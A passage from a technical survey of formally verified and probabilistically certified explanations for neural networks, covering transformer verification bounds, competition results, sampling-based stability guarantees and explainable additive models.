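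The guarantee covers every possible picture with the stated similarities, not just small changes to one picture. But it doesn't cover the encoder, usually a large convolutional network, that first turns the pixels into patches. If a few altered pixels reduced the similarity to the royal beak from 8 to 2, the proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to the picture. Names such as "royal beak" aren't part of the proof. Soria and colleagues added them to make the example easier to follow, and they acknowledge that prototypes have no direct link to human concepts.

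### Concepts

Concepts have names, but computing them requires more assumptions. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for a minimal set of concepts that preserves a classifier's prediction when all the others are erased. They use CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space. Their program turns captions about a concept, such as harbours, into a direction in that space, and translates the classifier's internal representation of a picture into the same space. It then removes the concepts outside the set, translates the result back and checks whether the prediction has changed.

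The tests covered CLIP itself, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on pictures of animals and objects (RIVAL10) and on satellite images (EuroSAT), with 150 to 300 concepts. Some explanations are short and sensible, such as "harbour" for a ship or "forest" for a deer. They also expose possible faults, since a network that recognises deer by the forest may fail on a deer in a car park. In each of the four groups of images in the main results, at least one erasure method needed five explanations or fewer to cover every image. These groups left out images whose prediction changed under the procedure even when the program kept all the concepts, so coverage across all images may be lower.

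Other explanations are strange. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five most widely applicable explanations. One explanation for ships was "boat, sausage, wreck and sea". The classifier may rely on something odd, or CLIP's direction for "fairy" may represent something else in a satellite image. Canizales and colleagues suspect that some of the implausible results for VGG-19 come from the translation into CLIP's space rather than from the classifier.

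The guarantee therefore depends on several steps that nobody has proved correct, including erasure. The program found an average of 548 sufficient sets for each correctly classified picture of a car with one erasure method, but 92 with another. A method called SPLiCE often changed VGG-19's predictions before it had erased anything, so Canizales and colleagues did not use it for that network.

The program also assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. With 300 concepts there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations to check, and this assumption reduces them to one. Canizales and colleagues support it with experiments but do not prove it. If it fails, "harbour" might preserve the prediction "ship" by itself but not together with "forest", and the program would wrongly label "harbour" as sufficient.

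Exact reasoning about inner units is possible without CLIP, but someone still has to work out what the units mean. Dethise and Canini's method can produce exact formulas for units in the middle of a network, but they warn that these may not be meaningful. Finding readable features inside large models is a separate research field.

### Evidence from users

Whether any of these explanations help people has to be tested, and most of the evidence is about other kinds of explanation. Soria and colleagues cite a user study by Davoodi and colleagues as evidence that people can interpret prototypes, and one by Colin and colleagues that casts doubt on the practical value of highlighting influential pixels. Neither study shows what people can do with a list of 200 prototypes that guarantees a prediction.

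Papers on guaranteed explanations often measure usefulness indirectly. Soria and colleagues use the size of an explanation as a sign of how readable it is, and Canizales and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge which concepts were relevant. A more direct test would ask people to use the explanations to predict what the network does with new pictures. Size is a poor substitute for this test. For example, "fairy" is a very short explanation for a field of crops, but it is hard to see what anyone would learn from it.

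## Which parts of a transformer defeat the encoding, and what has been proved about transformers so far?

A standard transformer is not piecewise linear, so a MILP cannot express it exactly, and no complete list of linear formulas exists for it. Finding a sufficient set of words is still possible in principle, because it requires only a proof that the prediction stays the same. Verifiers can build such proofs from upper and lower bounds, without a MILP. So far this has worked for small transformers, most of them with simplified parts.

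### One block, operation by operation

A transformer passes each token's list of numbers through a series of blocks. A typical block works as follows:

1. It multiplies each token's list by three trained matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value.
2. For each pair of tokens, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. The sum is the pair's score.
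3. For each token, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The token's result is the average of all the values, with these weights.
5. The block adds this result to the token's original list and normalises the sum.
6. A small feed-forward network processes each token separately, and the block adds and normalises again.

(Some models normalise before each step instead of after it.) A MILP can express only some of these operations:

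| Operation | Exact in a MILP? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values | yes | the trained weights are constants |
| Multiplying queries by keys | no | both factors depend on the input |
| Softmax over the scores | no | it uses exponentials and a division |
| Multiplying weights by values | no | both factors depend on the input |
| Adding the original list | yes | a sum is linear |
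| Layer normalisation | no | it divides by a number that depends on the input |
| Feed-forward network with ReLUs | yes | it is piecewise linear |
| Feed-forward network with GELU or SwiGLU | no | both use smooth curves |

The products in attention are a problem even without softmax. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. In attention, changing one word can change both the query and the key, and the product of two varying numbers is not linear.

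The nonlinear step in layer normalisation is the division by the standard deviation. For the list (x, 1, −1), the first output before the final rescaling is √2·x/√(x² + 3). This is 0 at x = 0 and 0.71 at x = 1. A straight line through these two points would reach 1.41 at x = 2, but the true value is 1.07.

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2 and many other models, is a smoothed version of ReLU. It returns 0.84 for an input of 1 and −0.16 for −1. SwiGLU, which many newer language models use, is harder to handle because it computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by the other. Designers could go back to ReLU, which several of the transformers in verification research use.

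A solver can ignore softmax in the last layer of a classifier because only the order of the scores matters there. Inside the network, the next step uses the weights softmax produces to average the tokens' values. Scores of 1 and 0.5 give the first token a weight of 0.62, while scores of 10 and 0.5 give it a weight of almost 1. The order is the same in both cases, but the averages are very different.

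### Attention with two numbers

The smallest useful example has two tokens, each a single number, x₁ and x₂. Let the query, key and value of each token all equal the number itself. For the first token, the scores are then x₁·x₁ and x₁·x₂, and the output is

w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, with w = 1/(1 + exp(x₁x₂ − x₁²)).

With x₁ fixed at 1, the output changes with x₂ as follows:

| x₂ | Weight w | Output | Straight line |
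|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.811 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In a ReLU network, a line like this would fail only because a ReLU had switched between the two ends, and a short enough interval would contain no switch. Attention's curve bends everywhere, so even a short interval is not straight. Attention therefore has no activation states for Dethise and Canini's method to find, and no finite list of linear formulas could describe it exactly. A faster computer would not help, which makes this a stronger limit than the growing number of linear regions in large ReLU networks.

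### What text generation adds

The inputs of a language model are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which sometimes makes exact checks easier. If only one token may change, a program can run the model on every alternative and check whether the prediction stays the same. For GPT-2, that takes 50,257 runs, one for each token in its vocabulary. The result is exact and needs no solver, so the same approach would work for a model of any size that can be run that many times. If two tokens may change, the number of runs rises to about 2.5 billion, and with ten it is about 10⁴⁷.

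Long texts also make attention itself larger. In GPT-2, each token looks at itself and the tokens before it. A text of 100 tokens has 5,050 such pairs, and one of 100,000 tokens would have about 5 billion. (GPT-2 cannot read a text that long, but many current models can.)

It is also less clear what an explanation of a language model should explain. A classifier predicts one class, whereas a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a separate step often picks one at random. An explanation could identify the words that guarantee that a certain token stays the most probable. A solver can ignore the last softmax in this case, because softmax doesn't change the order of the final scores. But the program may pick a different token. A guarantee about the token's probability would be more informative, but the solver would then have to handle the softmax.

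A language model produces a 200-token answer by making 200 predictions, each of which depends on the tokens before it. If a chatbot recommends surgery, no single output score represents that recommendation, and the chatbot could have worded it in many other ways. Each token could be explained separately, but 200 sufficient sets would not explain the advice. A guarantee for the exact wording would be too strict, because it would fail if a synonym replaced one word. Guaranteeing the meaning instead would require a formal test of whether two answers mean the same thing.

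### Straight pieces and quadratic programs

A MILP can still approximate each curve with short straight pieces. In the two-number example, a single line is off by about 0.05, and eight equal pieces reduce the largest error to less than 0.001. Doubling the number of pieces cuts the error to about a quarter of its previous size.

Products need an extra step. A program can rewrite them as squares,

q·k = ((q + k)² − (q − k)²)/4,

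and then approximate each square with straight pieces. This works for a few products, but a transformer computes far too many of them. Each layer of GPT-2 runs 12 attention computations side by side, called heads, and each query has 64 coordinates. For a text of 100 tokens, one layer multiplies about 3.9 million pairs of query and key coordinates, and about as many pairs of weights and values. Every product needs two squares, and every square needs several binary variables. MILP solvers already struggle with a few hundred undecided ReLUs.

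An explanation of the approximate network may not hold for the original. A program can avoid this by letting each result differ from its linear approximation by up to a known error. A proof then covers the original network too, but the program may find false counterexamples, and the errors can grow from layer to layer.

Another way is to change the model. Sparsemax is a piecewise linear alternative to softmax. For two scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. In the example with x₁ = 1, the weight of the first token is then 1 − x₂/2, and the output is

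1 − x₂/2 + x₂²/2.

The exponentials are gone, but the output is still a parabola because the weight and the value both depend on x₂. A solver for this network must handle products of variables as well as whole-number variables. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mention earlier work by Liao and colleagues that uses such a quadratic program to verify sparsemax transformers exactly, but they note that it scales less well than methods based on bounds. The method also cannot verify a softmax model unless someone retrains that model with sparsemax.

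### Bounds on softmax

Most transformer verifiers therefore use bound propagation, with additional rules for attention.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves one step of this calculation exactly. Given a range for each token's attention score and a lower limit on what each token contributes to the output, it finds the lowest weighted average that any scores within those ranges could produce.

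Raising one token's score pulls the average towards that token's contribution. With the other scores fixed, this always moves the average in the same direction, so the lowest average can be found with each score at one end of its range. The average is lowest when the tokens with the smallest contributions have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. To find where to divide the two groups, the program sorts the tokens by contribution and tries every cut-off point.

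For example, let three tokens contribute 0, 1 and 4, and let each score lie between 0 and 1:

| Tokens with a score of 1 | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 1.67 |
| the first | 1.06 |
| the first two | 1.04 |
| all three | 1.67 |

The lowest average is 1.04. With three tokens, the program tries four of the eight combinations of high and low scores. With 49 tokens, it tries 50 of the more than 500 trillion combinations.

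The result is exact for this step but not for the whole attention layer. In the two-number example, if x₁ is 1 and x₂ ranges from 0 to 1, the second token's score and contribution both range from 0 to 1. The worst case combines a score of 1 with a contribution of 0, which gives a lower bound of 0.5. But no input has this combination, because the score and the contribution both equal x₂, and the true minimum is 0.731. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no method can give a tighter bound if it uses only the separate ranges of the scores and contributions and ignores the connection between them.

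The verifier can also split the range of x₂ and bound each part separately. The lower bound rises to 0.62 with two parts, 0.68 with four and 0.71 with eight. Each doubling roughly halves the remaining gap but never closes it. In a ReLU network, by contrast, each ReLU becomes exactly linear once the program fixes it as on or off. For a transformer, enough splits can prove that the output stays above 0.7, but with these bounds no number of splits can prove that it never falls below its exact minimum. In practice, the number of splits needed matters more than this borderline case, because many values vary at once in a real model.

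Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested their method on small image classifiers that treat patches of a picture as tokens. The table compares it with CROWN, a standard form of bound propagation:

| Model and data | Radius | Proved by CROWN | Proved with Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, all digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
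| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The MNIST rows count only pictures that the model classifies correctly. The last two rows count all pictures and use both methods together. Their classifiers are weak, with an accuracy of 70.8% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 34.6% on CIFAR-10.

The method is also fast. On one set of small attention blocks, it proved 62.5% of the cases in less than a tenth of a second each, while a branch-and-bound verifier proved 50.0% given up to ten minutes per case. But all the models have a single block and no layer normalisation. The results for ten digits are also low even though the softmax step is now exact, which means that much of the difficulty must come from something other than softmax.

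### Bounds on products

Rezazadeh and Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax, while Liu and colleagues focus on the products of queries and keys. Both affect the result. Tighter bounds on the products narrow the ranges of the scores, and Vertex-Softmax could use these ranges directly.

Suppose a query coordinate q and a key coordinate k both lie between 0 and 1. Their product is then at most q and at most k, so either can serve as an upper bound. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09, so k is a very close bound and q is a loose one. At q = 0.1 and k = 0.9, the reverse is true. An earlier verifier by Shi and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues build on, always uses the same one of these two bounds.

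Taking the smaller of the two bounds would be better, but it is not a linear formula, and the number of cases would grow exponentially through the layers. Liu and colleagues noticed that it can be written with a ReLU:

min(q, k) = q − max(0, q − k).

They could therefore use the methods others had developed for bounding ReLUs. For any α between 0 and 1, the mixture (1 − α)q + αk is a linear upper bound on the product. A quick version of their program, BuFFeT, uses a simple rule to pick one of the two original bounds for each product. A slower version searches for the best α for each product, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

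They tested both versions on ten classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. Eight had one to six layers and represented each token with 512 numbers. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. For each of 1,400 tasks, the program looked for the largest radius within which no change to one word's embedding could alter the prediction.

With one layer, the new bounds made little difference. With six layers, the slower version proved radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier did, and for TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. This makes sense because a loose bound in an early layer affects all the later ones. But for six-layer models of film reviews, the slower version took an average of 974 seconds per task, compared with 13 for the quick version and 11 for the earlier verifier. Liu and colleagues do not report what share of predictions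 they could prove at a fixed radius, so their results can't be compared with the percentages for Vertex-Softmax.

The one- to six-layer models also use a simplified normalisation that is linear because it omits the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few real words may lie within a given radius in embedding space.

A verifier like this could in principle find a sufficient set of words. The deletion algorithm would call it once for each word in a review, perhaps 20 times, which seems feasible for TinyBERT. The later calls would be harder than anything in these tests, because all the words freed so far would vary at once, whereas Liu and colleagues changed one word at a time.

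### Vision transformers in the verification competition

The 2026 verification competition compares tools more directly. Its benchmark for vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of a picture, contains two CIFAR-10 networks with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and 59.8% accuracy, and the other has three layers and 62.2%. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team that proposed the benchmark deliberately made the networks small because transformers are hard to verify. The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear when the network runs because its mean and standard deviation are fixed after training.

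Each tool had 100 seconds to prove that a prediction holds when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255. The benchmark has 100 pictures for each network. It leaves out pictures for which a simple method already found a proof or an attack found a counterexample.

| Tool | Proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
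| n2v | 20 |

There are reasons to be cautious about ACT's perfect score. No tool found a counterexample for any of the 200 pictures, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal tools that give false proofs, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on two other benchmarks. Its proofs about transformers may still be correct, but until someone checks them independently, alpha-beta-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure.

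In the same competition, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 160 of 200 queries about ReLU-based ResNets that were at least 30 times as large. The comparison is rough because the datasets and the selection of pictures differ, but it suggests that a transformer's operations make verification harder even when the network is small.

Size matters less if only a few inputs can change. Another benchmark contains eight networks that generate a picture of a road with a car at a given distance, then estimate the distance from the picture. Some include a vision transformer, and the largest has 68 million parameters. But only five numbers can vary, namely the requested distance and four that control the surroundings. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 queries. Explaining a language model in terms of a few adjustable quantities might be easier for the same reason, if someone could find quantities that a reader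 can interpret.

### Proofs about text

The competition's benchmark for text, safeNLP, avoids the transformer. It uses two collections of sentences, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and the other of medical questions. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the benchmark uses lists of 30. A small classifier with 128 ReLUs then decides whether the sentence belongs to the relevant class, for example whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human.

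For each sentence, the benchmark uses generated variants with typing errors, changed words or different phrasing. The query is whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants.

Exact methods can easily handle the queries because the classifier has only one layer of ReLUs. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 within the limit of 20 seconds per query, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real text, as with the boxes that La Malfa and colleagues built around words.

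These proofs can be useful if the classifier filters messages before they reach a chatbot. For example, a company might want a guarantee that its chatbot always recognises the question "are you a robot?" in any of its usual forms. But the proofs cover only what happens after Sentence-BERT has turned a sentence into an embedding. If a new phrasing gets an embedding outside the box, the proof does not apply to it, even if a person would consider it the same question.

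In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues computed sufficient-word explanations that covered the whole network, from the word embeddings to the prediction, but those networks had no attention, so they were not transformers. The robustness proofs for transformers do not provide a sufficient set of words for a prediction.

### Proofs that use a model's mechanism

All of these verifiers treat a transformer as a series of operations to bound, whatever the model has learned. Researchers who understand how a model works can sometimes use that knowledge to write a shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for tiny transformers that pick the largest number from a short list.

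With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are about 16.8 million lists, so a computer can try them all. But the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. A shorter proof can use how the model works. If the attention layer gives most of its weight to the largest number, and the rest of the model copies that number to the output, it is enough to bound the error at each step instead of running the model on every list.

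Gross and colleagues compared 102 such proof strategies on 151 trained models. Each proof gives a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than a guarantee about one prediction. Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the model's weights that the mechanism does not explain. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these worst cases add up. This would probably be a much bigger problem in a large language model, where researchers understand only a small part of the mechanism.

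*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to the attention in the first two layers of a real language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Its proofs do not cover the next token. The method encloses the possible values in zonotopes, shapes that keep track of which values vary together. For the second layer, the calculation covers the whole first layer and the layer normalisation that follows, so it keeps the operations that most other work leaves out.

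At a radius of 0.001, the method proved 47.9% of 480 statements about attention in the second layer, while CROWN proved only one (0.2%). The 480 statements come from only five texts, with 12 heads and eight positions in each. This is clear progress for a model of this size, but more than half of the statements remained unproved after just two layers, and GPT-2 has 12 layers.

### How far this is from current language models

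Current language models are much larger still. Kimi K2, an openly available model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses about 32 billion for each token. Its full size is about 8,000 times that of this GPT-2 and 13 million times that of the larger vision transformer in the competition.

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of parameters, as the road pictures with five varying numbers show. The network's depth and how freely its inputs can vary matter at least as much. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, ten times as many as the deepest text classifier that Liu and colleagues tested, and bounds tend to loosen with every layer. A user can change any part of a prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues let a single word move by a small distance.

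## What guarantees remain if exactness or the original model is given up?

A large image or language model can still come with a guarantee, but only one that allows exceptions. A program can establish such a guarantee by running the model on a few hundred random variations of an input, however many parameters the model has. Guarantees without exceptions are easier to get for models with a simpler structure, but so far those models mostly work with tabular data, and a proof about one does not apply to the large model it might replace.

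### Sufficient with high probability

An ordinary sufficient-feature explanation rules out every change to the free features that would alter the prediction. A probabilistic one only ensures that such changes are rare. Let f be the classifier, x the input and S the set of fixed features, and draw a random input z from a distribution D. S is sufficient with probability 1 − δ if

Pr[f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S] ≥ 1 − δ.

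With δ = 0.05, up to 5% of the random inputs may get a different prediction. (Explanations from FAME and FaVeX allow no exceptions within their radius.)

A program can check a given set without access to the model's weights: it only has to draw inputs, run the model and count. Finding the smallest set is still hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that for ReLU networks with n features, even getting within a factor of n^0.99 of the smallest size is NP-hard. Returning all n features gives a set at most n times too large, and in the worst case a fast method can't be expected to do much better. Practical programs therefore use search rules that may miss short explanations.

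*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents the best-known program of this kind. An anchor is a rule such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'". When the rule holds, the prediction has to stay the same in at least 95% of random variations. The program starts with an empty rule and keeps adding the condition that seems to raise this percentage most. It draws extra samples when two candidates are hard to tell apart, and stops when the samples give high statistical confidence that the rule has passed 95%. The rule may still be longer than necessary, because the search is not guaranteed to come close to the best rule, as *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out.

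Anchors can expose odd behaviour. One system answered "dog" when asked what animal was in a picture, and the anchor was only the word "What". It also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations.

The 95% depends on how Anchors varies the input. For text, it replaces the words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. For images, it keeps the segments in the rule and covers the rest with another picture. In one test, an image network assigned a probability of more than 90% to "beagle" for several such composites, including some in which the dog was under water or had a human body. The percentage for an image therefore applies to these composites, not to ordinary photographs.

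### Stability certificates

An explanation can also be fragile because revealing more of the input changes the prediction. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LIME picked out the patches that mattered most in a picture of a sea turtle. A vision transformer still recognised the turtle from those patches alone, with the rest of the picture blank. Revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

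Their method measures how often this happens. It divides a picture into 196 patches and keeps the 49 with the highest scores. The stability rate for a radius r is the proportion of all ways to reveal up to r more patches that leave the prediction unchanged. With r = 3, there are 529,544 ways. The program picks N of them at random, all with equal probability, and counts how many keep the prediction. The estimate is within ε of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

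N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the error of the estimate, not a perturbation radius. With ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 3.0/0.02, or 150 samples. If the prediction stays the same in 144 of the 150, the estimate is 96%, and the true rate is at least 86% with 90% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of patches, so 150 runs are enough for a model of any size. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires about 15,000 runs.

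Jin and colleagues tested the method on a vision transformer, two ResNets and the language model RoBERTa, using 2,000 images and 10,653 tweets. On the images, patches chosen by LIME and SHAP were more stable than those chosen by gradient-based methods, but the methods were harder to tell apart on the tweets.

An earlier method gives a guarantee without exceptions, but only for a modified classifier. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, blank out features at random, keep each one with probability λ, and average the classifier's outputs. An extra patch is visible in only a share λ of the cases, so it can change the average probability of any class by at most λ. At worst it lowers the top class by λ and raises the runner-up by λ. The prediction is therefore safe for up to

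(p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

extra patches, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. With λ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, this is 1.4, so the guarantee covers one extra patch. Even a completely confident classifier would get only two. A smaller λ allows more, but the classifier then sees less of each picture and makes more mistakes.

### Which cases the probability covers

The method of Jin and colleagues keeps the picture and the explanation fixed. It randomly chooses only which hidden patches to return to their original state, and the rest stay blank. The resulting rate does not apply to new pictures or to patches chosen on purpose.

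If only one of the 529,544 combinations changed the prediction, a test with 150 samples would find it about once in 3,500 attempts. If one particular patch changed the prediction whenever it was visible, the stability rate could still be 98%, because that patch appears in only 2% of the combinations.

A larger radius does not solve this. With r = 100, almost all combinations reveal about half of the 147 hidden patches, because there are far more ways to choose 74 patches than to choose one, so the rate barely reflects the effect of small additions. Jin and colleagues mention a more cautious version, which computes a separate rate for each number of extra patches and uses the lowest.

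They also offer a certificate for "hard" stability, which they define as no combination changing the prediction. For ε = δ = 0.1, the certificate requires 22 samples without a single change. This supports only the claim that at most 10% of combinations change the prediction, with 90% confidence, which is weaker than hard stability.

For language models, rare exceptions can matter more than the typical case. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in a million times, a test with 10,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time. A service that answered the prompt 100 million times would still give about 100 harmful answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling usually can't prove that the probability of harm is above zero. Its method steers the model towards harmful outputs to get a better lower bound on that probability.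 Attackers also search for exceptions instead of sampling at random, and they may already know one if someone has trained a secret trigger phrase into the model.

A statistical guarantee can also fail when the data changes over time. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), a method for a 1.5-billion-parameter language model produced sets of possible answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The actual rate fell from 88.6% to 81.1% as the data changed. The model's feature scores also varied so much between runs that their stability was harder to certify than the predictions.

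A sufficient explanation can consist of training data instead of inputs. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for a small set of training examples, and of reasoning steps within them, that is enough to train a model whose risk of error stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee also holds only with a stated probability. The method can help show which data a model's reliability depends on, but it doesn't identify which words in a prompt led to a particular answer.

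### Networks trained to give their reasons

Another way to avoid a long search is to train the network to produce the explanation itself. Bassan, Eliav and Gur add a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each input passes through the network twice. The second time, only the chosen features keep their values. Training then minimises

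prediction error + λ × disagreement between the two passes + ξ × size of the explanation.

Without the last term, the network could select every feature. The designer sets the weights λ and ξ, and a higher ξ gives shorter but less reliable explanations.

What happens to the other features in the second pass determines what "sufficient" means. They can take a fixed neutral value or random values, or an attack can search for small changes that alter the prediction. The table shows results with attacks for the three image datasets and with a neutral placeholder for the two text datasets, IMDB (film reviews) and SNLI (pairs of sentences):

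| Data | Network | Features kept | Explanations that passed the test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | feed-forward | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |
| IMDB | BERT | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89% |
| SNLI | BERT | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32% |

Each explanation takes about a millisecond or less, though training takes about twice the usual computation. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Anchors took about two minutes per ImageNet picture. Its explanations were much larger, covering 20% of the picture, but 88.9% passed the same test.

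None of these explanations comes with a proof. An image explanation passed if an attack failed to change the prediction, but a stronger attack or a verifier might succeed. Almost one in five ImageNet explanations failed even this test. For a small enough network, a verifier could check each explanation with a single query, which would combine the method's speed with a guarantee.

It is also unclear how much the shortest explanations reveal. In a version that filled the other pixels with random values, the network needed only about five of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and its two passes agreed 99.1% of the time. No person could recognise a digit from five pixels in noise. Training rewards any signal that makes the second pass repeat the first answer, whether or not the network relied on that signal in the first pass.

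### Additive models

A neural additive model makes proofs easier because it gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Suppose an additive model answers "yes" when the total of its feature scores is at least zero. The worst case for a group of features is the sum of their separate worst cases. In an ordinary network, a verifier has to consider the features together because the effect of changing one depends on the others.

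Suppose the total is 6, and allowed changes to five features can lower it by at most 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. If we start with the smallest drop and work up, we can free the first three features, because together they lower the total to exactly zero. The explanation then has two features, and no smaller one exists. If the deletion algorithm starts with the feature whose drop is 6, it can't free any others and returns four features. Both explanations are minimal, but only the one with two features is minimum.

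*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. A verifier narrows down the largest drop for each feature until the order of the features by drop is certain. These queries are easy because each involves a network with a single input, and they can all run in parallel. The algorithm then uses binary search to find the longest list of features that can vary together. If the 15 features with the smallest drops can vary, so can the first ten, and the algorithm only needs to try longer lists.

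For a model with 30 features, this search takes about five queries on the full model. The deletion algorithm would take 30 to find a minimal set, and checking every set to find a minimum one would take about a billion. The reduction from linear or exponential to logarithmic applies only to this second stage. The first stage needs separate queries for each feature, so the total number of queries still grows with the number of features.

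The results on three datasets, compared with deletion in an order based on each feature's sensitivity, are:

| Data | Features kept | Features kept by deletion | Time | Time for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 s | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 s | 408 s |
| HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 s | 250 s |

The new method was slower on HELOC. On the credit data, deleting features in a good order did almost as well, but deleting them in a fixed order left 12.4 features.

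The same experiments show that sampling can easily give wrong explanations. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only five to seven seconds and gave shorter explanations, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on HELOC. One likely reason is that the search stops at the edge of what is safe, where missing the minimum even slightly makes the explanation wrong.

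### Adding interactions between features

A purely additive model can't represent interactions between features. For example, warm weather might increase bicycle hire more on a Sunday than on a Monday, but such a model has to add the same amount on both days. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models with small networks for pairs or larger groups of features.

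When groups of features can overlap, finding a minimum explanation is provably as hard in the worst case as for general networks, even if each group contains only a fixed number of features. The groups' separate worst cases can't be added, because they may require different values of a shared feature. For example, two groups might contribute −2 and 3 when the shared feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is always 1, but adding the separate worst cases gives −4.

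One solution is to add up the groups' worst cases even when the groups share features. If a set of features is sufficient when a shared feature can take a different value in each group, it is also sufficient when that feature has only one value, though the set may be larger than necessary. Another solution is to allow only a few interactions and merge all groups that overlap. The merged groups share no features, so their worst cases add up exactly, and the program finds a smallest sufficient set.

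In both versions, a verifier bounds how far each group can lower the total for every choice of which features in the group are free. A MILP solver then picks the smallest set of fixed features that keeps the total above zero. The binary variables represent choices of features instead of ReLUs, so there are far fewer than in an exact encoding of a large network.

With every pair of features included, the method was faster than deletion on eight of nine datasets but gave the shortest explanations on only four. With few interactions, it gave the shortest on all nine. These are five of them, compared with the better of two deletion orders:

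| Data | Accuracy | Features kept | Features kept by deletion | Time | Time for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 72.5% | 31% | 55% | 216 s | 1,620 s |
| HELOC | 74.1% | 21% | 55% | 710 s | 2,991 s |
| COMPAS | 68.0% | 20% | 24% | 40 s | 168 s |
| Bicycle hire | 91.6% | 24% | 29% | 243 s | 582 s |
| California housing | 87.8% | 16% | 16% | 50 s | 10 s |

Leaving out most of the interactions lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, on the housing data, and raised it by 1.6 points on HELOC. According to Refaeli and colleagues, models with interactions are much more accurate than purely additive ones. For bicycle hire, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with groups of four, but finishing the computation became much harder. A merged group of six features has 64 possible choices of free features, and the number doubles with each feature added.

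This limits the method to problems where small groups of inputs carry most of the information. The meaning of a pixel in a photograph or a word in a long text can depend on hundreds of others, so groups of six would probably capture very little of what a large model does.

### Proofs about a simpler stand-in

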